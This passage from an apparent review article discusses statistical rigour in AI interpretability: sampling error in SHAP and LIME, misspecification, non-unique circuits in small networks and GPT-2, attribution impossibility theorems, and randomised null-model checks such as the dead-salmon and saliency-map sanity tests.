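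Pair terms made almost no difference in Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger model that Alibaba released in 2024. Erramilli pushed its activations in one direction in each of eight layers and measured how strongly the model favoured refusing a request over complying. He calibrated the effects at two intervention sizes and tested them at a third. The held-out R² was 0.9829 with separate effects and 0.9835 with all 28 pair terms. The average error was slightly larger with the pair terms, although an improvement of up to 5.65% was within the uncertainty.

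Pair terms are therefore worth adding when the error on held-out interventions stays above the noise and the extra terms reduce it repeatedly. Whether they are needed also depends on how the investigator divides up the network. Erramilli illustrates this with a small program, compiled into a transformer, that detects the letter A followed by B. If the list of components includes the finished detector, separate effects predict the output perfectly, but if it includes only the detector's inputs, separate effects explain about half of the variation and a pair term is needed for the rest. An interaction between two components may thus result from the choice of components as much as from the model.

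### Sampling error in SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME also work from samples. If a SHAP score is the average of 500 independent samples with a standard deviation of 1, its standard error is 1/√500, or about 0.045. Suppose two features score 0.30 and 0.25, each from its own 500 samples. The standard error of the difference is about 0.063, which is larger than the gap of 0.05, so another run could easily reverse the two features' order.

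Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for the number of samples needed to settle a close pair at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 / gap)² · (s₁² + s₂²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two features' samples. In the example, each feature needs about 3,070 samples, and a gap half as large would need four times as many. This is a minimum because it places the expected gap at the threshold for significance, so about half of all runs would still fall short. The investigator also cannot simply keep sampling until the ranking looks significant, since each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker provide sampling methods that account for this repeated testing.

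They also tested completed rankings, checking the top feature against all the others, then the second, and stopping at the first rank they could not confirm. For more than a quarter of the 30 people examined using a neural network trained on German credit data, they could not confirm even the top feature at the 5% level. Other cases are easy to confirm. For one person in US census data, marital status was so far ahead of the other features that 100 samples were enough.

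KernelSHAP, a widely used version, estimates all the scores in one regression, so their errors are related and the simple calculation above does not apply directly. Its scores also vary with the choice of reference records. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated runs on a credit dataset. The top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons when the reference records were a random sample, and in 32.0% when they were selected by a better method.

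The simplest check is to run the method again without changing anything, to see how much its explanations vary. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used this check while studying how explanations change when a data pipeline rounds people's ages into bands. Patel kept an income model fixed and explained its predictions for 120 people under six banding schemes. SHAP's score for age changed by more than the variation between identical runs under all six schemes, but LIME's did so under only two. Under the other four, someone comparing a single LIME explanation from before the rounding with one from after it could not have told the effect of rounding from chance.

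Rounding may still have affected LIME. Patel used the same random draws before and after rounding, but different draws to measure the noise, so a real effect could be smaller than the noise. He also found that LIME's own measure of fit hardly changed even where its scores did, so a steady fit is not evidence that the scores are steady.

### What an interval leaves out

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give each score a credible interval, a range that contains the target value with a stated probability if the method's assumptions hold. Both methods treat each of the model's outputs as a linear prediction plus random error, then calculate the uncertainty from the size of the errors and the number of altered inputs. They can also estimate how many more altered inputs are needed to reach a chosen interval width. Halving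 the width takes about four times as many inputs in total. For images of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the precision required.

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) designed a newer method, EAGLE, to use fewer inputs. It chooses the altered inputs that should reduce the uncertainty most while staying close to the case it is explaining. In *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, they show that early queries contribute much more than later ones.

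Slack and colleagues tested their intervals by calculating them from 100 altered inputs and checking whether they contained the scores calculated from 10,000. A 95% interval should contain the score 95% of the time. Depending on the data, BayesLIME's intervals did so 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, and BayesSHAP's 87.9% to 98.4%. This is good evidence that the intervals capture sampling error, but no evidence that a linear explanation suits the model, because the scores from 10,000 inputs came from the same kind of linear fit.

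Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of inputs grows without limit, the width of the interval shrinks to zero, but the mismatch between the linear explanation and the model remains. Their methods report that mismatch as a separate error term, so a reader who looks only at the intervals will miss it. The accuracy guarantees that Chugh and colleagues derive for EAGLE also assume that the model's outputs follow a linear rule plus noise.

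An interval also covers only the sources of variation that its method accounts for. *RoSHAP* (2026) repeatedly resamples the data to see how much SHAP scores vary, but leaves randomness in the model itself to future work. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found that in 68% of them, retraining the same model with a different random seed could change which feature SHAP ranked first. This instability matters mainly when someone reads the ranking as a fact about the data. Similarly, an interval around a mimic's SHAP scores leaves out the difference between the mimic and the system it imitates.

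Even valid intervals can mislead someone comparing two features. Suppose feature A's score lies between 1 and 3, and feature B's is always half a point lower. Their intervals overlap, but A always scores higher. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) therefore recommends calculating the range of the difference between two scores. If that range includes zero, the order of the two features is undetermined, but it may still be possible to rank both above a third.

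### The trade-off between simplicity and error

An explanation must be simpler than the model to be of much use, and the simplification itself causes error. The following figures are for a model that returns the square of a single input between 0 and 1. Each row gives the smallest possible worst-case error for one form of explanation.

| Form of explanation | Largest error |
|---|---|
| A constant | 0.5 |
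| One straight line | 0.125 |
| Two straight lines | 0.031 |
| Four straight lines | 0.008 |

With unlimited samples, an investigator could find the best single line exactly, but it would still be wrong by 0.125 in places. She can reduce this remaining error, called misspecification, by using more lines or by explaining a smaller range of inputs. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the best line is wrong by at most 0.005, which is why LIME can use a linear model to explain a small region around one input.

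Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states this trade-off in general terms. He measures an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. For each limit k on that length, he defines the explanation error as the smallest error of any explanation within the limit. Raising k never increases this error, because every explanation allowed under the old limit is still allowed.

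Rao also proves that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output from the model for at least one input. If it matched the model everywhere, its shorter program would also compute the model, so the model would be no more complex than its explanation. But the two might differ only on an input that never occurs in practice. Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. That may be true if a rule demands accuracy on every possible input, but the proof does not rule out a simple explanation with a very small average error on the cases a regulator cares about.

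The problem gets harder as the number of features grows. For models whose outputs change at a limited rate, Rao constructs an explanation by dividing the input space into a grid and giving one value for each cell. With ten divisions per feature, two features need 100 cells and ten features need 10 billion. A grid this large may be necessary when nothing else is known about the model, but a model that uses only one of its ten features has a much shorter explanation.

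Rao's measure cannot serve as a practical score, because no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. It also does not match the restrictions that explanation methods impose. The squaring function is simple on Rao's measure because a very short program can compute it, but a method that permits only one straight line will always explain it badly. Misspecification in practice therefore depends on both the form a method allows and how complicated the model is.

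*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines residual risk as the lowest average error that any permitted explanation can achieve, and asks researchers to report it alongside their uncertainty. They cannot observe it directly, because a fitted explanation also contains estimation error. But they can keep adding measurements and track the error on held-out interventions, which falls as estimation error shrinks. Once the error levels off, the remainder comes from misspecification and noise in the test measurements, and repeating the test interventions shows how much of it is noise. If the rest is too large for the intended use, researchers need a richer form of explanation, a different list of components or a narrower claim.

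## Checking whether the evidence fits only one explanation

A low error on held-out interventions shows that an explanation fits the model. A different explanation may fit just as well, so an investigator also has to look for alternatives. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one of the permitted kind that fits the evidence.

### Three choices that decide the answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this definition precise by listing what the investigator has to choose. She chooses the questions to ask of the model, such as what it outputs on ordinary inputs or what it outputs when someone switches off a particular node, and how much weight each question gets. She chooses which explanations to permit, for example all circuits or all linear probes. She also chooses a measure of error, D, for cases where an explanation's answer differs from the model's. The overall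 error of an explanation e is then an average over the questions q:

L(e) = average of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The explanation is identifiable if only one permitted e has the lowest L. The same network can pass this test under one set of choices and fail it under another, so a claim that a circuit is unique means little unless the researcher states all three choices.

The definition ignores differences that the investigator has decided in advance not to count. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that anyone can turn one faithful circuit into another by adding a variable that never affects the output, or by expressing an internal value in different coordinates. Few people would call the result a rival explanation. The rivals worth looking for differ on something the investigator wants to know.

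### Why more of the same data cannot help

Collecting more data reduces estimation error, but it cannot separate explanations that predict the same data. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, show this in one line. Let o stand for everything the investigator observes and z for something hidden, such as which of two attention heads supplied an answer. The observations occur with probabilities p(o). A proposed explanation adds q(z | o), the probability of each hidden value given what she observed:

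p(o, z) = p(o) · q(z | o)

For any observation, the probabilities in q add up to 1, so summing over the hidden values gives back p(o) whatever q is. Suppose a model answers 90% of prompts correctly. One explanation is that the first head supplies every answer, and another is that the two heads supply half each. Both fit the 90%, and running a million prompts instead of a thousand would only measure the 90% more precisely.

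Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an epidemic, where the number of recorded cases depends on how many people are infected and what fraction of infections doctors detect. A count of 100 could mean 1,000 infections with a tenth detected, or 200 with half detected.

Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove a general version. If two possible states of the world produce data with the same probabilities but have different right answers, no estimation method can converge on the right answer in both. Its estimates have the same probabilities either way, so they cannot converge on two different values. More computing power does not change this. The remedies they list are a new study design, stronger assumptions, outside evidence, a different target, or reporting every answer the data allow. An investigator with full access to a network has an advantage over an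 epidemiologist because she can intervene whenever she likes to get a new kind of evidence.

### A network with two sufficient pathways

The two-node network from the opening section is small enough to work through completely. Its input X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is A OR B. The four possible circuits contain neither node, only A, only B, or both. To run a circuit, the investigator fixes every node outside it at 0, so setting an outside node by hand doesn't change the circuit's prediction.

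The table gives the share of inputs on which each circuit's output differs from the network's. The last column weights the five questions equally.

| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

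Without interventions, three circuits fit perfectly. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the one with both nodes and leaves a tie between A and B. No other preference that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

Setting the value of one node at a time rules out every circuit except the full one. When the investigator sets A to 1, the network outputs 1 for every input, but the circuit with B alone still copies the input, so it is wrong whenever X is 0. When she sets A to 0, the network still copies the input through B, but the circuit with A alone outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1. Preferring the smallest circuit would therefore have rejected the full circuit, the only one that matches the network in both tests.

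Switching off one node can make it look unimportant, but the result becomes useful evidence once the investigator compares it with each candidate circuit's prediction.

As long as some permitted explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can only remove explanations from the set that fits perfectly. A researcher therefore cannot make an explanation identifiable by dropping questions, because that can only enlarge the set.

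### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. One is underspecification, where the investigator permits so many explanations that more than one fits the evidence. This mainly affects methods that look for patterns without intervening, such as probes and feature attribution. For example, two mimic models may agree on every logged case but rely on different features. The remedy is to permit fewer explanations, for instance by requiring a probe to be linear or penalising complicated explanations.

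Overdetermination occurs when the network itself contains several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour, as in the A OR B network. It mainly affects causal methods such as circuit discovery. Narrowing the permitted explanations does not help, because the small circuits are the misleading ones. The remedy is to run more informative tests, usually through more targeted interventions.

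Both remedies have limits. A penalty on complexity may select one explanation, but Mukundan and colleagues note that it can do so even when the observations haven't identified one. The researcher should therefore report the penalty as an assumption. Richer interventions do provide evidence, and choosing them was easy with two nodes. In a large network, however, a second pathway may operate only on certain inputs, and the researcher won't know beforehand which interventions will expose it.

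### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how common the problem is on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched in both directions that researchers normally use.

They first started from circuits, running every possible one as a standalone network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, keeping only readings that matched its activations. The circuits had 535.8 such readings on average, or 45,543 in all. Next they started from algorithms, taking two formulas for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the formula's intermediate steps should. They found 159 perfect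 matches, including some for each formula. This second result matters more because the test already used interchange interventions, which copy activations from one input into a run on another. Such interventions are enough to identify a single explanation for the A OR B network, but they did not do so for this one.

A circuit from another of their XOR networks had 24 valid readings. In half of them, a certain neuron computes NAND, which is off only when both inputs are on. In the other half, it computes NOR, which is on only when both inputs are off. The neuron's activations are the same in both cases, but the readings use different thresholds to separate "off" from "on".

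Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search skipped any circuit that kept more than about 70% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm.

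When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the counts fell, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn a great many tasks, so these counts cannot simply be scaled up to them. Méloux and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

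### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives to one they have found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using a task where the model must complete a sentence with "Bob" rather than "Alice". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Each circuit chose the right name every time with the rest of the network set to zero. Across 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and had 11 connections in common.

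Chen and colleagues reduced those 11 connections to three that still gave the right name 86.7% of the time. None of the three was essential on its own, since removing any one from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two cut it to about 31%.

Researchers already knew that some components of GPT-2 act as backups, staying mostly inactive until someone disables the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are different because all of them are active in normal use. Their main test supports only the weaker claim that each circuit can do the task when everything else is disabled. It does not show how much the intact model relies on each one.

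The test is also easy to pass, because a circuit only has to rank one name above another. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two different error measures. When circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the stricter measure leads the search to keep connections that have nothing to do with the task. The stricter measure also rules out circuits that match the model on the choice of name but differ from it elsewhere, although an overlap of 34% is still far from a single circuit.

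Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, searched a smaller space completely. Each question took two steps. For example, the answer to one question about *The Lion King* is "Scar", but the model has to identify "Simba" first. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small language model and overwrote their activations with values from the simpler question whose answer is "Simba". Across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer.

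Rival subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly favored the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it strongly favored it. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because the line between slight and strong was chosen after some of the results were known. The pattern is still plausible, since a small effect can change a close decision and many groups of neurons can produce one. The search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so it would have missed any rivals outside them.

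### What feature attributions leave open

Feature attribution scores are often used as evidence of how a model behaves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that inferring behavior from these scores can be worthless when the attribution method is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

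Two models with one feature each show the problem. In both, the feature's value is 1 and the baseline is 0. The first model's output falls from 0 to −1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then climbs back to 0 at 1 and keeps rising. The second model is the mirror image, so its output climbs to 1, returns to 0 and keeps falling. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is zero for both models. But a small increase in the feature above 1 would raise the first model's output and lower the second's, so the zero score doesn't mean that the feature has no influence in either model.

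The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, whatever rule she applies to the score, the accuracy she can guarantee for every model that rises plus the accuracy she can guarantee for every model that falls is at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours that meets their assumptions.

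Those assumptions are mild for neural networks. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the question is about. The possible models must include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere.

The guarantee covers the worst case, so explanation methods might do better on a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method's scores to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat chance by much on images.

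The theorems leave several things possible. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. Gradients reliably describe sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, an investigator can query the model directly. If she tries n random values of one feature, Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance of detecting that the model responds to it as:

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the range over which the feature varies, ε is the smallest response worth detecting, and L is the steepest rate at which the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, for ten features, a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. They consider it an advantage that the method requires the investigator to decide what she wants to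 know before she starts.

*The Attribution Impossibility* adds a computer-checked theorem about feature rankings. When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models may rank two of them in opposite orders. A single ranking for all those models must then be wrong about at least one model, unless it leaves the pair unranked. Like the instability under retraining described earlier, this limits claims about the data more than claims about one fixed model.

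### Does an explanation have to be unique?

A realist would respond that the network runs a particular algorithm whether or not researchers have found it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues similarly that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. The A OR B network fits this view well, since it has two working pathways and the ambiguity disappeared once the investigator asked better questions. But a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats identifiability as a precondition for realist claims, not as an objection to them. The neuron that can be read as NAND or NOR is harder for the realist, because its activations are fully known and the open question is which description of them to use.

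Others would choose among explanations as scientists often do, by preferring those that are simpler or have other virtues. This is a reasonable response to underspecification. It works less well for overdetermination, where it can end in a tie or, as in the A OR B network, select circuits that an intervention then refutes. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

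A third view is that a set of explanations can be an acceptable answer. On this view, someone studying the A OR B network without interventions would report that either pathway is enough and that the data fit both. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, offer some support from larger models. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. But circuits found with one group of words also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search had sampled from a set of interchangeable circuits.

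*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found much less agreement. Mahale ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small for the same name-completion task under 15,840 combinations of published settings, then translated each resulting circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU AI Act. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement. The most common statement, at 41%, attributed the behaviour to early layers, while the next, at 28%, attributed it to late layers. Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but 27% of pairs still disagreed about whether the early, middle or late layers were responsible after Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size. The circuits also behaved differently from one another, so they were not the same mechanism described in different ways.

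The two studies varied different things, which probably explains much of the contrast. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but kept the method fixed, while Mahale changed the method, including how to disable components and how to score the result. Mahale's analyses therefore in effect addressed different questions, so their different answers are not strictly a failure of identifiability. Such differences are still a problem for a regulator who receives filings from two companies about the same system. Requiring both companies to state which questions their analyses addressed would help. Mahale's study covers only one model and one task.

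Whether a set of explanations is good enough depends on how someone plans to use it. Mukundan and colleagues suggest checking whether the planned action remains justified for every possibility the evidence allows. All three circuits that fit the A OR B network correctly predict its ordinary output, so an engineer who only needs that prediction can use any of them. If she wants to stop the behaviour, the choice matters because the circuit with A alone implies that disabling A would be enough, when in fact B would still produce the behaviour.

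## Running the method on randomised models

Even a tiny network can have tens of thousands of explanations that fit, so a search method might also find one in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists reports of this happening with feature attribution, probes and even causal methods. An investigator can check for it by applying the same method to a null model, which is built to lack the mechanism in question. The null model is usually a network with the same architecture as the original but random weights. If it yields an equally good explanation, the original explanation is not evidence of anything the original network learned.

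### A dead salmon and a picture of a bird

The best-known example is the dead-salmon study from the opening section. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed the fish 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. For each voxel (a small block of the scanned volume), they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, they found an "active" cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

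A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so noise alone should push about 130 of them past that threshold. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained. Standard software already offered such corrections, but about a quarter of the brain-scan studies they checked in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had not used one. The salmon paper appeared in 2010 and later won an Ig Nobel Prize. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, the paper changed how researchers think about these corrections.

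In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran a similar check on image classifiers. A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a picture that highlights the important pixels. Adebayo and colleagues made maps for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random values and made the maps again. They randomised the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, in one version of the test and a single layer at a time in another. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could memorise the labels but did no better than guessing on new images.

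Plain gradients changed substantially in these tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight broad regions. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, did not change much. Its map of a bird stayed almost the same even after every layer had random weights. The map also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines sharp changes in an image without using a model.

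With Integrated Gradients, the bird was still recognisable after several rounds of randomisation, because the method multiplies gradients by the pixel values, so the shape of the input stays visible. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero. A person looking at the two maps could easily have missed this change.

The salmon's active voxels were noise, and a second scan would probably have picked out different ones. But Guided Backpropagation highlights the bird's outline every time. Correcting for multiple tests cannot remove a result this consistent, so the investigator has to compare the trained network with random ones directly.

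### Calculating a p-value

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test with four steps.

1. Choose a test statistic T, a number that measures how good the explanation is. For a probe, T could be its accuracy on examples left out of its training.
2. Run the method on the trained network and calculate T.
3. Build B null models, run the whole method again on each one, and calculate T each time.
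4. Count the null models that did at least as well as the trained network, and calculate:

p = (1 + number of nulls at least as good) / (B + 1)

Suppose an investigator builds 100 null models and three of them match or beat the trained network. Then p = 4/101, or about 0.040, which is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If eight did, p would be 9/101, or about 0.089.

The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the B + 1 networks, so the chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less would be at most 5%, however many null models the investigator used. But the number of null models limits how small p can get. With 20, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, so p would exceed 0.05 if even one null model did as well as the trained network. With 100, the minimum is about 0.0099.

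The number of null models matters when the investigator tests many layers. A simple correction for 12 layers divides the threshold of 0.05 by 12, giving about 0.0042, and p can only get that low with at least 239 null models. She could instead define T as the highest accuracy in any layer and calculate the same maximum for every null model, which leaves only one test.

Some "dead salmon" artefacts can remain after a test against fully randomised networks, since up to one random network in 20 would still pass at the 5% level. The paper's further claim that none can remain is therefore too strong.

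### Three probing experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each. Two of the tasks use BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In the first, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe on each layer to classify the sentences as favourable or unfavourable. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. But none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT, although the gap tended to widen in the later layers.

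This result shows that these probes' accuracy, though it looked impressive compared with guessing, was not evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about it, because a different probe, or more sentences, might have revealed a difference.

The second task was to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers did significantly better than the randomised copies, and they beat the copies by a much smaller margin than they beat always guessing the most common answer.

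In the third experiment, the researchers trained probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null models kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer) but had random weights in the layers above. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which means much of the geographic information was available before any layer had processed it. Random layers reduced the R² to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and the final ones scored about 25 standard deviations above the random layers.

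The number of standard deviations in a gap depends partly on how much the null models differ from one another. If their R² values had a standard deviation of only 0.004, a gap of 0.1 would equal 25 standard deviations. The investigator should therefore report the gap itself as well as its significance.

### Why a random network beats chance

Much of the information a probe needs is already in the input, and random weights preserve some of it because they tend to transform the same word in a similar way each time. The word "terrible" still produces a recognisable pattern in the activations, and a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn to associate that pattern with hostile ones.

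Suppose guessing gives 50% accuracy, a probe on a random network gives 70%, and a probe on the trained network gives 73%. The probe on the trained network is 23 points above chance, but 20 of those points were available without training the network. Accuracy above chance shows that the activations contain the information. The extra 3 points over the random network show that training made the information easier for this kind of probe to read, but neither result shows that the model uses it.

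### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of components, called latents, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one recognisable concept. Because there may be tens of thousands of latents, researchers often have a language model describe what activates each one, then score the description by whether a model can use it to recognise text that activates the latent.

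In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three kinds of null model: the network before training, a network with every weight redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of the trained weights, and a network redrawn in the same way except that it kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also fed the trained model random noise in place of embeddings, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

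In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The descriptions were often accurate even for random networks, but they described simple patterns. One latent in the untrained network responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes.

Heap and colleagues found the difference, which the standard scores had missed, by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained network, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents responded to many different words that fitted a single description. In the random networks, the spread stayed low, and latents that responded to many words tended to have poor descriptions. The measure is only a rough guide to how abstract a latent is.

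The problem lies in the scores. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models, and they point to evidence that the scores sometimes work. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was wider in their smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that the same kind of score separated the two well in one-layer networks. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because many of its concepts are tied to particular, infrequent words, so a method can find them in the text itself.

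Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, the directions the latents stand for were fixed at random values. In another, they could move only a little from random starting points. In a third, the weights that determine when each latent becomes active were random. These restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the latents were, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Each still learned something, because the rest of the autoencoder trained normally. But the scores can't be good evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions if random ones do nearly as well.

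### Choosing a null model

| Null model | Question it answers | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| All weights randomised | Did training contribute to the result? | Does not show which part of the network contributed |
| Layers randomised, embeddings kept | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? | Leaves out whatever the embeddings learned |
| One block of layers randomised | Does the result depend on what this block learned? | Information may bypass the block |
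| Activations rotated at random | Does the result depend on which neurons carry the information? | A linear probe can undo the rotation |
| Probe's labels shuffled | Do the activations predict the labels at all? | Tests only against chance |
| Model retrained on shuffled labels | Does the explanation depend on the true link between inputs and labels? | Needs a new training run |
| Early checkpoint, saved during training | Did later training contribute to the result? | May already contain the mechanism |

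The null model has to suit the claim being tested. Rotating the activations preserves all the distances and angles between them, so a standard linear probe will do equally well before and after. Every null model would score the same as the original, and p would be 1 whatever the network had learned. Rotation is a good test of the claim that a particular neuron represents a concept, because it mixes that neuron's value with all the others.

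The way a model is randomised also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures, the trained model was more similar to networks with redrawn weights than to the network saved before training. They suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and their redrawn weights kept the trained size. An investigator who used only the untrained network for comparison might therefore mistake an effect of weight size for evidence of a learned mechanism.

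Most of these null models take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that rotating activations, randomising one block or shuffling a probe's labels requires at most one run of the model per null. Retraining on shuffled labels takes much more compute and is rarely practical for a large language model.

### Objections to randomisation checks

Critics of the saliency-map checks agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but they dispute what passing or failing a check shows. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can cause a method to fail. For example, each image in a standard set of handwritten digits contains only a digit. A good map for the trained network should highlight that digit, and a map for a random network may reasonably do the same.

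They therefore designed tasks in which the maps for the trained and random networks ought to differ. In one, each picture contained two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so the method that had failed the original check now passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failure shows only that, for some combinations of method and task, the network's architecture alone can produce something that looks like an explanation, not that the method is insensitive to the weights in general.

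This is a good reason not to discard a method because of one failure, but the failure still matters to someone working on the task where it occurred. If a method gives the same map for a trained network and a random one, the map cannot help them find out what the trained network learned, even if it happens to highlight the right object.

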